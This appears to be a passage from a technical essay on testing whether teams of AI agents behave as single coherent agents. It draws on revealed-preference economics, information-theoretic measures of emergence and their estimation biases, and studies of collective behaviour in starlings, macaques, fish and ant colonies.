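Here $u_t$ is the utility of bundle $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money. For the team, this gives $u_2 - u_1 \le -2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -2\lambda_2$. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

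The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious a violation is. An analyst counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction $e$ of the money spent, and finds the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. A fully consistent system scores 1. The team scores 0.8, because each month's alternative cost 8 of the 10 spent. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen bundle, and shows that drawing prices at random avoids this.

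### One decision-maker or several who bargain

A group that fails these tests might be chaotic, or its members might each have stable goals and bargain efficiently. Economists faced the same question about households, because data on families often don't fit a model with one decision-maker.

Their test uses the Slutsky matrix, which shows how purchases respond to prices. If $q_i$ is the amount of good $i$ that a household buys, $p_j$ the price of good $j$ and $y$ its income, then

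$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j} + q_j\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial y}.$$

The second term is the effect of giving the household enough money to still afford what it bought before the price rose. For a single decision-maker, this matrix must be symmetric, so a compensated rise in the price of tea changes purchases of coffee exactly as much as an equal compensated rise in the price of coffee changes purchases of tea.

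Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what happens when several people bargain efficiently, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. With $k$ members, the matrix is a symmetric matrix plus one of rank at most $k-1$. For a couple, this means

$$S_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + a_i b_j,$$

where $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $b_j$ is how much the price of good $j$ shifts bargaining power towards one partner, and $a_i$ is how much that shift changes purchases of good $i$. A couple has only one balance of power, so one such term is enough. Among $k$ members, power can shift in $k-1$ independent ways.

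Browning and Chiappori tested this on surveys of household spending in Canada. The data for people living alone were consistent with symmetry, but the data for couples were not. The couples' departure from symmetry was consistent with rank 1, as efficient bargaining requires. Browning and Chiappori also rejected income pooling, the assumption that a couple's purchases depend on their total income, not on who receives it.

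The contrast with people living alone makes it less likely that the couples failed because of a general fault in the method. But consistency with rank 1 is weaker evidence of efficient bargaining than it appears. *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) models couples in which each partner spends their own income selfishly, taking the other's spending as given. If both contribute to every shared good, the departure from symmetry has rank at most 2, so rank can sometimes distinguish selfish spending from bargaining. But if the partners have identical preferences, the rank is at most 1, and for one common type of utility function there is no departure.

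To apply this test to a team of AI agents, a developer could give the team a budget, vary the prices of computing time, data and other resources, and measure how its purchases change. Each agent should also take the test alone, as the single people did, because an inconsistent member could make the team inconsistent. The rank condition for two members can fail only with at least five goods, and the condition for ten members only with at least 21.

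Income pooling would be easier to test, because a developer could credit the same number of tokens to one agent and then to another. If the team's purchases change, the team isn't acting as a single agent with one budget. Even if they stay the same, it might not be a single agent, because selfish couples in Lechene and Preston's model also pool their income when both partners contribute to every shared good.

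Engineers have adapted a related test to groups of machines. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022) applies it to radars that divide up power, and defines coordination as efficient bargaining with a weight for each member's influence. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) presents the test as a version of Afriat's theorem for several agents, so an analyst can run it by checking linear inequalities. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) describes a mixed-integer program that makes the test practical when the analyst sees only the group's total.

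According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a group passes the test for "coordination" if each member's own choices satisfy GARP. The name is misleading, because two strangers who make consistent choices in the same market would pass. The team that buys computing and testing would also pass, although its total purchases violate GARP. An analyst who finds this combination can reject a single decision-maker but can't conclude that the members are working together.

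### Coherence in single language models

A team's inconsistency may come from its members, so it matters how consistent individual language models are. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide and found average CCEI scores above 0.997, higher than those of human subjects. The tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Developers often assign roles to the members of a team, such as economist or biotechnology expert, and Andrews cites Wen's finding that giving a model such a role substantially reduces its compliance with GARP.

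Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models have preferences that fit a utility function and become more coherent as models grow larger and more capable. Evidence from later studies is mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, which supports the claim.

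In a harder test, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote six variations of each, making the outcome steadily better or worse. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements, with 20 trials per pair. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

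| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. The pass mark is strict, since one small dip among seven points counts as a failure. It is also lenient in one respect, because a model that always chooses the varied statement passes even though its choices don't depend on how good the outcome is.

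The two results are compatible, because a model can rank a fixed list of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when someone changes how good an option is. The second test is more relevant for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation.

Testing members separately also doesn't show how they will behave together. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed agents about topics such as taxes and soft drinks, then paired them for conversation. Pairs who both liked something averaged 4.8 out of 5 for agreement, but pairs who disliked it just as strongly averaged only 2.6. Predictions of a pair's joint view based on the surveys would often be wrong.

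No one appears to have published a test of GARP or transitivity on the joint choices of a group of language-model agents, although biologists have run choice experiments on whole ant colonies. A developer could easily run a basic test by restarting a team before each choice, so that it can't copy its earlier answers, and counting the cycles in its choices among ten or more options.

### Six copies that follow one rule

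Passing such a test wouldn't show that a team responds sensibly to its situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a ten-round game. Each copy starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool each round. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, there is a probability $p$ that all the players lose whatever they have left.

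If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep $40(1-p)$ units. If everyone contributes 2 per round, the pool reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when $p$ is above one half, and it has no benefit when $p$ is zero.

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, whether the risk was high, low or zero, and 99.7% of players contributed exactly 2 in every round. Seen alone, the high-risk games would look like one agent dividing a task perfectly among its parts. Four of the five models contributed at zero risk, and the exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed about the same at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%.

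Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes at every positive risk, but not why it contributes at zero risk. The wording of the prompt also affects contributions. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Gemini's average contribution fell from 20.0 to 1.4 units at zero risk but stayed at about 20 units at 10% risk.

The success of identical copies is weak evidence of how they treat other partners. When one of six Gemini agents was replaced with a Qwen3-235B agent, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. The Gemini agents may still have cared about the target, since nobody could react after the last round, but they could have contributed a little extra earlier as a precaution.

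A transitivity test wouldn't detect any of this, because a group that always chooses the equal split never contradicts itself. An analyst would have to assume that the group wants to keep more units, which would make giving up units at zero risk a mistake. Varying the risk then tests whether the group pursues that goal, not just whether its choices are consistent.

### Whether one agent has to be consistent

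A system can make consistent choices without being an agent. Suppose a programmer ranks ten options and stores the winner of each of the 45 pairs in a table. A program that looks up the answers will never produce a cycle, but it has no way to choose between options that aren't in the table. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function fits a consistent set of choices, not that anything in the system represents or pursues that utility. Many utility functions usually fit equally well. Andrews also stresses that a coherent system's goals could be terrible.

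A group can be one agent without being perfectly consistent. People violate GARP, and did worse than GPT-3.5 on Chen and colleagues' test, but we still predict them successfully from their goals. Holding a group to a stricter standard would be unreasonable. It would be fairer to give individual people or AI agents the same choices and use the CCEI to compare the severity of their violations with the group's.

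Some violations also come from a change of goal. If a team buys mostly computing for one project and mostly testing for the next, its combined record may violate GARP even if its choices within each project were consistent. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch. For a team, the equivalent is to test each project separately.

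## Estimation error, null models and the observer's choices

The scores for COPYING, PARITY and the other example groups came from known probabilities. An analyst studying real AI agents has to estimate the probabilities from recordings, and estimation errors can make independent agents look coupled. Even a perfect estimate would depend on choices the analyst made beforehand, such as which components to count as separate agents.

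### Why short recordings exaggerate dependence

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose two agents toss fair coins independently and an analyst sees only two rounds. One time in four, both coins change between rounds. Each agent's value then seems to determine the other's, and the plug-in estimate of their mutual information is 1 bit. In every other case the estimate is 0, so it averages 0.25 bits although the true value is 0. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* points out that mutual information can't be negative, so noise can only push the estimate upwards when the true value is 0.

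Small samples also miss rare outcomes, which makes behaviour look less varied than it is and the estimated entropy too low. The entropy of a pair suffers most because a pair has the most possible outcomes, and mutual information subtracts that entropy. With $N$ observations and $K$ possible outcomes, the plug-in entropy falls short by about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

and the Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back. Applying it to all three entropies in the formula for mutual information shows that the estimate is too high by about

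$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

The table applies this to two independent agents over 100 rounds. Each agent's behaviour is spread evenly over a range, which the analyst divides into equal bins. The true mutual information is always 0.

| Bins per agent | Possible pairs | Average plug-in estimate | Miller-Madow correction | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.000 bits |
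| 3 | 9 | 0.030 bits | 0.029 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 5 | 25 | 0.126 bits | 0.115 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 0.689 bits | 0.584 bits | 0.105 bits |

With ten bins, each possible pair occurs only once on average, too rarely for the correction to work fully. A recording of 1,000 rounds would lower the uncorrected estimate to 0.06 bits. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) advises testing corrections on mutual information itself, because an error that is negligible for an entropy can be large relative to the mutual information.

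*On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) describes stronger corrections that remove almost all the bias but can make the estimate vary wildly from sample to sample. Another option is to avoid bins and work from the distances between neighbouring data points. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) proves that the best-known estimator of this kind is also biased, with a negative bias in one limiting case.

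### Scores that subtract many estimates

The practical criterion $\Psi$ adds one estimate of mutual information and subtracts one for every agent, so it is usually biased downward. Suppose each of ten agents shows a random digit in every round, and the macro variable is the last digit of their sum. Neither the agents' digits nor the macro variable predicts the macro variable's next value, so the true $\Psi$ is 0. But over 100 rounds, each of the eleven estimates averages about 0.69 bits, and $\Psi$ averages about 0.69 − 6.89 = −6.2 bits. This error shrinks as the recording gets longer, whereas the double-counting of redundancy that Sas and colleagues correct would remain even with unlimited data.

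The bias can also be upward if the macro variable has many more values than each agent. If two agents each toss a coin every round and the macro variable is the pair of results, $\Psi$ is about 0.02 bits too high over 100 rounds. An analyst therefore can't assume that an uncorrected $\Psi$ is a conservative estimate.

In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the equivalent problem for the O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates. They simulated sets of three variables with known scores, using 2 to 50 bins and 500 to 20,000 observations, with 30 trials at each setting. Independent variables looked synergistic. With 50 bins and 10,000 observations, their average score was −3.11, closer to the lowest possible score of −5.64 than to the true value of 0. Three 50-bin variables have 125,000 possible combinations of values, so 10,000 observations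 leave most of them unseen.

Truly synergistic sets had the opposite error and looked less synergistic than they were. Sets of identical copies had almost no error once there were more observations than bins. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the structure the analyst is trying to discover. A Miller-Madow correction helped independent sets only when the number of observations was well above the square of the number of bins, and made the error worse below that.

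Gehlen and colleagues then examined health data on 1,684 people, with ten bins per variable. Simulated independent sets of that size averaged −0.377 before correction and −0.142 after it. Both values almost exactly matched the peak of the distribution in the real data, so most of the apparently synergistic sets were probably independent. The most synergistic set they considered medically meaningful scored −0.691 before correction and −0.592 after it, well below the simulated averages.

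They had to discard many other high-scoring sets. Of the 20 most synergistic sets, 18 contained a ratio, such as one kind of fat as a share of all fats, which can't be computed without knowing both quantities. The synergy in these sets is real but only reflects arithmetic. Logs of AI agents could contain the same kind of synergy, for example if an analyst records the number of messages, the number of words and the average words per message as three separate variables.

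### What each null model rules out

A null model is shuffled or simulated data without the effect the analyst is looking for. The analyst might calculate a score for 1,000 shuffled copies of a recording and call the real score significant if fewer than 50 copies reach it. The copies' average score also estimates the bias, which the analyst can subtract from the real score.

The meaning of a significant result depends on which dependencies the shuffling removes. Completely scrambling every agent's series removes all of them, including each agent's dependence on its own past, so an agent with memory can produce a significant result without coordinating with anyone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used four kinds of more selective null models.

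| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Explanation ruled out by a higher real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the agents' identities within each round | The set of values in each round | Lasting differences between agents | It doesn't matter which agent does what |
| Shift each agent's series by a different number of rounds | Each agent's habits and memory | The timing between agents | Individual habits are enough |
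| Cut the series into short blocks and shuffle them | Patterns within a block | Patterns across blocks | Brief habits are enough |
| Simulate agents that don't coordinate | The task, its feedback and individual rules | Responses to other agents | The task and its feedback are enough |

STEADY has a $\Psi$ of 1 bit for its even-or-odd sum although its agents ignore each other. Shifting the series in time gives a null model that corrects for this. A constant series is the same after any shift, so STEADY's score stays at 1 bit, no higher than its null model's, and STEADY correctly fails the test. In PARITY, shifting one agent's series by a round makes the sum even or odd at random, which lowers $\Psi$ from 1 bit to 0, so PARITY correctly passes.

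Shuffling identities leaves PARITY's score at 1 bit, because the sum stays the same and neither agent's value alone predicts it. The unchanged score means that the agents' coordination doesn't depend on fixed roles, not that they are uncoordinated.

Block shuffling requires a choice of block length. Blocks of two rounds preserve only half of the original transitions between successive rounds, so any habit that links one round to the next is half as strong in the null model. Longer blocks preserve more of these habits but leave fewer blocks to rearrange.

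Simulated agents can provide the most demanding comparison because they can face the same incentives and feedback as the real agents. But if the simulated agents are less capable or have shorter memories, the real group might outperform them for that reason alone.

### Comparing groups with different amounts of information

Null models can also help an analyst compare two groups. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) show that noise alone can reverse the balance between synergy and redundancy. In their example, two correlated sources contribute equally to a target. With little noise, minimum mutual information (MMI) gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy. With a hundred times the noise variance, it gives 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy. The sources relate to the target in the same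 way in both cases, but an analyst would call the first system synergistic and the second redundant. Dividing by the total information doesn't help, because synergy and redundancy shrink at different rates as noise increases.

Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one, and report the share of them that have less synergy. They tried this on brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy was lower under all three drugs than under a placebo, but so was total information. Measured by this share, synergy was higher under the drugs than under the placebo.

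The method also made the results from two definitions of redundancy more similar. When Liardi and colleagues divided synergy by total information, the two definitions gave poorly matched estimates of how each person's synergy changed, with correlations of 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. When they used the null models instead, the correlations rose to 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79, although only the increase for psilocybin was statistically significant.

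This is useful for comparing two teams of AI agents that exchange different amounts of information. It doesn't show that the members of either team interact, because the random systems used for comparison may themselves contain synergy. The result also depends on how the analyst generates those systems. Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what a realistic random brain would look like, and nobody knows what a realistic random team of AI agents would look like either.

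### Agents that react to the same signal

Suppose two trading agents watch a public price that rises or falls at random each round. Each agent buys after a rise and sells after a fall nine times in ten, and otherwise does the opposite. They never communicate, but they make the same choice 82% of the time, so their choices share 0.32 bits of mutual information.

The agents can even seem to influence each other over time. If the price repeats its last movement nine times in ten, knowing agent 1's present choice improves a prediction of agent 2's next choice by 0.05 bits, even when agent 2's present choice is already known. The same is true with the agents swapped, so transfer entropy would show influence in both directions although neither agent influences the other.

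A longer recording would only make the analyst more confident in this mistake. Shifting the agents' series in time doesn't reveal it either, because the shift also breaks the link that the price creates between them, so the real data still beat the null model. Several other controls do work:

- **Compare rounds with the same signal.** Among rounds that follow a rise, one agent's choice reveals nothing about the other's, and their mutual information is 0.
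- **Replay the signal to separate copies.** The analyst runs the group twice with the same prices, then pairs agent 1 from the first run with agent 2 from the second. These two can't have interacted, but they agree just as often.
- **Change one agent's choice.** If agent 1 sells when it would have bought, agent 2 carries on as before, provided the trade is too small to move the price.

The first control can create a false dependence between agents if they affect the signal. If two agents toss fair coins independently and a public display shows whether the tosses match, the tosses share 1 bit of mutual information within the rounds that match. Riedl's experiment has this kind of signal, because the agents see whether the sum of their guesses was too high or too low. A safer control for such a task is to simulate agents that respond to the feedback without trying to coordinate.

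### An audit of claims about coupled language models

In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) found a similar confound by disabling part of a simulator. Liu measured how far each agent's answers were from an even spread over a set of categories, averaged this over agents and rounds, and divided by the average for isolated agents that worked with text. A score above 1 was supposed to mean that interaction amplified the agents' biases.

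In simulations, groups working with text averaged 0.84 and groups working with images averaged 1.40. But the simulator contained a module that disturbed the answers of any agent given an image. When Liu switched off only this module, the image groups' average fell to 0.87 and the text groups' average didn't change. Image agents that couldn't communicate still scored between 1.48 and 1.55 with the module on, and about 1 with it off. The module therefore accounted entirely for the high scores.

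Liu also audited earlier claims made with related scores. The evidence for one claim, that the network connecting several models amplified their biases, was statistically indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.59). For another, the manuscript contained a placeholder instead of a measured baseline. A score for the effect of memory ranged from 0 to 15.05 across at least seven versions of the experiment because the baseline kept changing. An apparent jump from 0.88 in simulation to 3.30 with real models came from only five repetitions, and the score was close to 1 when Liu controlled the agents' roles and ran 15 repetitions. Liu had tested only five of the 11 conditions on real language models.

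Three GPT-4o-mini agents that exchanged information about images scored 1.72, which Liu presents as the first real evidence of amplified coupling. The baseline, however, was again isolated agents working with text. The audit should also have tested isolated GPT-4o-mini agents working with images, but the paper reports no such test. The images could therefore have shifted each agent's answers separately, just as the simulator's module did.

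Liu's comparison with mutual information supports this doubt. In the simulations, the mutual information between pairs of agents stayed between 0.95 and 1.00 times its baseline in every condition. Liu treats this as a weakness of mutual information because the measure did not separate images from text. A better explanation is that the image module changed what the agents said without making them more dependent on each other, so mutual information correctly showed no increase.

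The procedure that exposed the module is still useful. Before claiming that a behaviour is emergent, a researcher should find every component that could produce it by design, disable each one, and measure again with the same random seeds.

### Choices that more data cannot settle

The number of categories also changed Liu's results. With the image module on, one simulated group scored 0.88 with three categories, 1.03 with five, 1.42 with ten and 2.87 with twenty. The same group would seem to dampen or amplify biases depending on how finely the analyst sorted its answers.

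This also applies to measures other than Liu's score. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory of information decomposition doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy. Suppose two agents each show a number from 0 to 3 in every round. At the start of a run, they are both assigned at random to the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3) and stay there. Within that half they choose at random, except that their sum must be even or odd depending on whether it was even or odd two rounds earlier.

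In the first row of the table, each agent is a separate part, the data are the agents' exact numbers, the macro variable is whether their sum is even or odd, and the prediction is for two rounds ahead. Every other row changes one of these choices. The scores are calculated from exact probabilities, so they have no sampling error.

| Analysis | $\Psi$ | Emergent by this test? |
|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 1 bit | Yes |
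| Treat both agents as a single part | 0 bits | No |
| Use the half they are in as the macro variable | −1 bit | No |
| Predict one round ahead | 0 bits | No |
| Record only lower or upper half, as 0 or 1 | 0 bits | No |

$\Psi$ doesn't need a definition of redundancy, but synergy does, and a longer recording wouldn't settle the disagreement between definitions about STEADY.

This freedom also makes false positives more likely. An analyst who tries every combination of five macro variables, four time lags and three bin counts performs 60 tests. If there is nothing to find, about three will be significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing one analysis in advance avoids the problem. If that isn't possible, the analyst can repeat the whole search on every shuffled copy and compare the best real score with the best score from each copy.

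### Whether emergence depends on the observer

Examples like these suggest that emergence depends on the observer's frame, as Abel and colleagues argue agency does. One can reply, as with agency, that the answer is objective once the observer's choices are fixed. Anyone who applies the original choices to the two agents above will get 1 bit.

The reply works well for time lags, bins and macro variables. The scores for one and two rounds ahead are consistent because they measure different things about the same group. Whether the sum is even or odd gives no information about the next round but complete information about the round after that, and both facts would hold even if nobody had measured them. Two analysts who disagree about whether this group is emergent can resolve this by stating which variable and lag they mean.

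The choice of parts is harder to defend in this way, because an analyst can remove any emergence by calling the whole group a single part. But some divisions are better justified than others. If a developer can replace or shut down two agents separately, that is a practical reason to treat them as two parts.

The reply is weakest for the definition of redundancy. Two analysts can agree on the parts, the target, the lag and every probability, and still disagree about whether STEADY has any synergy because they define redundancy differently. Fixing a definition makes the calculation objective, but they can't use the calculation to decide which definition captures what they meant by "more than the sum of its parts". If a group's synergy is positive under one reasonable definition and zero under another, its emergence does depend on the observer, and neither more data nor a clearer question about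 the group can remove that dependence. This problem doesn't arise for groups such as PARITY, where all definitions without negative terms give the same answer.

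## Measurements on animal and human groups

Biologists were measuring flocks, schools and colonies long before anyone measured groups of AI agents. Many of them describe the groups' behavior as collective computation, in which each member has part of the information and the members' interactions turn it into an output for the whole group, such as a flock's direction or a colony's choice of nest. Most of the studies only record the group, so they can't fully separate the members' influence on each other from their reactions to the same surroundings. But in the ant experiments, the researchers changed the colonies' options.

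### Starling flocks and magnets

Thousands of starlings can fly in one direction without a leader. To find out whether this requires anything more than birds aligning with their neighbours, Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, analysed 21 flocking events with between 122 and 4,268 birds each. They built a maximum entropy model, which is the most random model that still matches a chosen measurement. Here the measurement was how closely each bird's direction matched those of its $n_c$ nearest neighbours, averaged over the flock. With $\vec s_i$ for the direction of bird $i$, as an arrow of length 1, the model is

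$$P = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left[\frac{J}{2}\sum_i \sum_{j \in n_c^i} \vec s_i \cdot \vec s_j\right].$$

The product $\vec s_i \cdot \vec s_j$ is 1 if two birds fly in the same direction and 0 if they fly at right angles. $J$ is the strength of alignment, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Once Bialek and colleagues had fitted $J$ and $n_c$, their model had no free parameters left. It predicted how correlations between pairs of birds change with distance across the whole flock. It also predicted correlations among sets of four birds and, given the directions of the birds at the edge, the directions of individual birds inside.

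Pairwise models don't always work this well. If three coins always show an even number of heads, only four of the eight combinations can occur, but a maximum entropy model fitted to the pairs would make all eight equally likely. The starling result suggests that flight directions contain little dependence that pairs fail to capture. But the flock's alignment was at least 0.935 out of 1 in 20 of the 21 events, so there was little variation in which to detect any.

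Each starling seemed to interact with about 21 neighbours. When Bialek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated flock, it overestimated the number of neighbours almost threefold, probably because birds keep changing neighbours. Correcting for this gives about 8, close to the 7 that an earlier study found by a different method. The number didn't depend on how tightly packed the flock was, which is some evidence that starlings respond to each other and not just to the same events. A gust of wind or a hawk would more naturally affect all the birds within a certain distance, and so more birds in a denser flock.

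The equation for the flock is identical to a standard model of a magnet, in which atoms align with their neighbours until the whole magnet points one way. Attributing a goal to the magnet doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour, so describing a flock with the same equation isn't evidence that the flock is an agent.

### Fights in a macaque society

The speeds of starlings are also correlated over long distances. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) attributes this to flocks being near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour where small local changes can spread through the whole system.

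Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2016), in *Control of critical behavior in a small-scale social system*, looked for a critical point in a society of captive pigtailed macaques. They analyzed the 48 socially mature members of an 84-member group, whose fights Flack had recorded over four months in 1998. A fight between two macaques can grow when others intervene or a combatant turns on a bystander.

A simple model shows why distance from a critical point matters. If each fighter draws in $m$ others on average, a fight that starts with one animal in a very large group will eventually involve an average of $1/(1-m)$ animals. That average is 2 when $m$ is 0.5 and 10 when $m$ is 0.9. Raising $m$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20. At the critical point, $m = 1$, only the size of the group limits the average.

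Daniels and colleagues concluded that the macaque society was near a critical point. They also found that some animals contributed more than others to the size of fights, so changing the behaviour of a few individuals could move the society towards or away from that point.

*Sparse code of conflict in a primate society* (2012), by the same three researchers, shows that a list of small subgroups whose members tended to fight together efficiently summarized the group's fights and helped to predict new ones. *Evidence of strategic periodicities in collective conflict dynamics* (2011) describes the triad as the fundamental unit of conflict in this group. An animal's decision to fight depended on its relation to a pair of others, so an analyst who studied only two animals at a time would miss this pattern.

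In 2016, Daniels, Krakauer, Flack and Christopher Ellison proposed two general measures of how collective a group's behaviour is. Amplification is how strongly the behaviour of the whole group responds to a change in one part. Decomposability is how far that behaviour can be divided into separate contributions from individuals, with no remainder that only larger subgroups can explain. Together, the measures would distinguish COPYING, where only changes in agent 1 are amplified, from PARITY, where changes in either agent are amplified and the group's behaviour can't be divided between them.

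Both measures can be high in a group that has no goal. A society near a critical point is prone to large fights, but that is little reason to think it is trying to have them. Shared causes are also a problem, since a late meal could make many animals aggressive at once.

Flack, Krakauer and Frans de Waal had already tested one kind of influence in a captive group of 84 macaques by removing the animals that policed others' fights. Conflict and aggression increased, which is good evidence that the policing animals affected the rest of the group. It also means that a few powerful individuals did much to limit conflict, so a group-level goal isn't needed to explain the group's relative calm.

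### U-turns in a school of fish

Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, measured influence moment by moment. They put groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where the fish could only swim on or turn back, and recorded 455 collective U-turns in ten one-hour trials. For each ordered pair of fish, they calculated local transfer entropy:

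$$t = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{fish 2's next movement} \mid \text{fish 2's past, fish 1's past})}{p(\text{fish 2's next movement} \mid \text{fish 2's past})}.$$

Suppose fish 2's own past gives it a 10% chance of turning now, and learning that fish 1 has already turned raises that chance to 40%. If fish 2 does turn, the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Learning that fish 1 is still swimming straight might instead lower the chance to 5%. If fish 2 turns anyway, the score is −1 bit, because watching fish 1 made our prediction worse. Ordinary transfer entropy averages over all moments and can't be negative, so it doesn't show these negative scores.

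The scores were small while the school swam steadily and peaked during U-turns. Fish that had already turned were informative about those still turning, while fish that had not yet turned were misinformative. The first fish's turn therefore could not be predicted from the others, and the last fish's turn was the most predictable. A fish's heading was most useful for predicting another fish's turn 0.12 seconds later, which could reflect a tetra's reaction time.

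White curtains surrounded the tank and a box isolated it from vibrations, so outside triggers probably don't explain most of these turns. Influence within the school is harder to trace. If fish 3 follows fish 2 and fish 2 follows fish 1, fish 1 can help predict fish 3 even if fish 3 never looks at fish 1. Crosato and colleagues acknowledge that transfer entropy doesn't measure causation and that their pairwise analysis can't detect synergy. It would miss, for example, a fish that turns only after two particular neighbours disagree. Sas and colleagues' corrected $\Psi$ scores for schools of ayu go beyond pairs, but they have the weaknesses of minimum mutual information.

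Researchers can avoid part of the problem by controlling one member of the group. Crosato and colleagues mention experiments that used transfer entropy to study how schools of zebrafish respond to a robotic replica. If the experimenters choose the replica's movements independently of the fish, any response must be caused by the replica.

### Integrated information in fish and people

A measure that compares the whole group with its parts might detect what pairwise measures miss. *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* (Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2020) applies such a measure to schools of ayu. Integrated information theory scores a set of elements by how much its behaviour would change under the cut that changes it least. The paper reports a jump in the distribution of scores between schools of three and schools of four. Neither mutual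 information nor total transfer entropy showed such a jump.

A school of four has more joint states and more possible cuts than a school of three, so some of the difference could come from the calculation. But simulated boids gave quite different results from the real fish, so the calculation probably doesn't explain all of it. The timescale also matters. In *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (2020), the same team tried intervals of up to one second. The score separated schools by size and degree of integration at intervals close to the fish's reaction time, and the differences among interactions seemed to fade at longer intervals.

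Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, tested whether integrated information is related to performance in human groups. Four-person teams with higher scores did better on a wide range of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with higher scores wrote better articles. The score for people and computers communicating over the internet rose during the six years studied.

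The first two results are encouraging because they link the measure to an outcome that wasn't part of its calculation. But they don't show that integration improves performance, because capable people may find it easier to coordinate, and a good article may attract editors who respond to each other's changes. An experiment could test this by assigning people to teams at random, restricting communication in half of the teams, and checking whether performance falls along with the score.

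Even then, a high score would be evidence of effective interaction, not of a shared goal. The internet became more integrated by this measure, but attributing goals to it does little to help predict its traffic.

### Ant colonies and an inferior option

The ant experiments come closer to testing agency because they examine what the group chooses. *Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, and a colony has to choose a new home when its nest is destroyed. Scouts search for sites, and if enough of them gather at one, they carry their nestmates there.

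Stephen Pratt and his student Susan Edwards studied nest choice using a decoy, a third nest that is clearly worse than one of the other two. Many people and animals change their preference between two good options when a decoy is added. An agent with a fixed utility function would not, because a third option doesn't change the value of the first two.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes Edwards and Pratt's experiment on 26 colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, a species whose colonies have 50 to 200 ants. Nest A was dark, which the ants like, but had a wide entrance, which is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies split about evenly between the two, so even a modest influence could have changed the choice of many colonies. Edwards and Pratt then added a decoy, such as a nest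 that resembled B but was even brighter. The decoys had no effect, although this one should have made B more attractive by comparison.

This result is limited on its own. With 26 colonies, a share near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The decoys might also have been too weak to influence any ant.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested the second possibility by giving isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on which decoy they had experienced, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy.

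Majority voting can produce cyclic group preferences even if every voter is consistent, whereas the ant colonies chose consistently even though individual ants did not. A one-agent model with stable preferences therefore predicts a colony's choice better than a lone ant's, which is the kind of evidence that the behavioural standard of agency requires. The ants' shared surroundings could explain why their movements are correlated, but this does not undermine the claim, which is about how the colony responds when the researchers change the nests.

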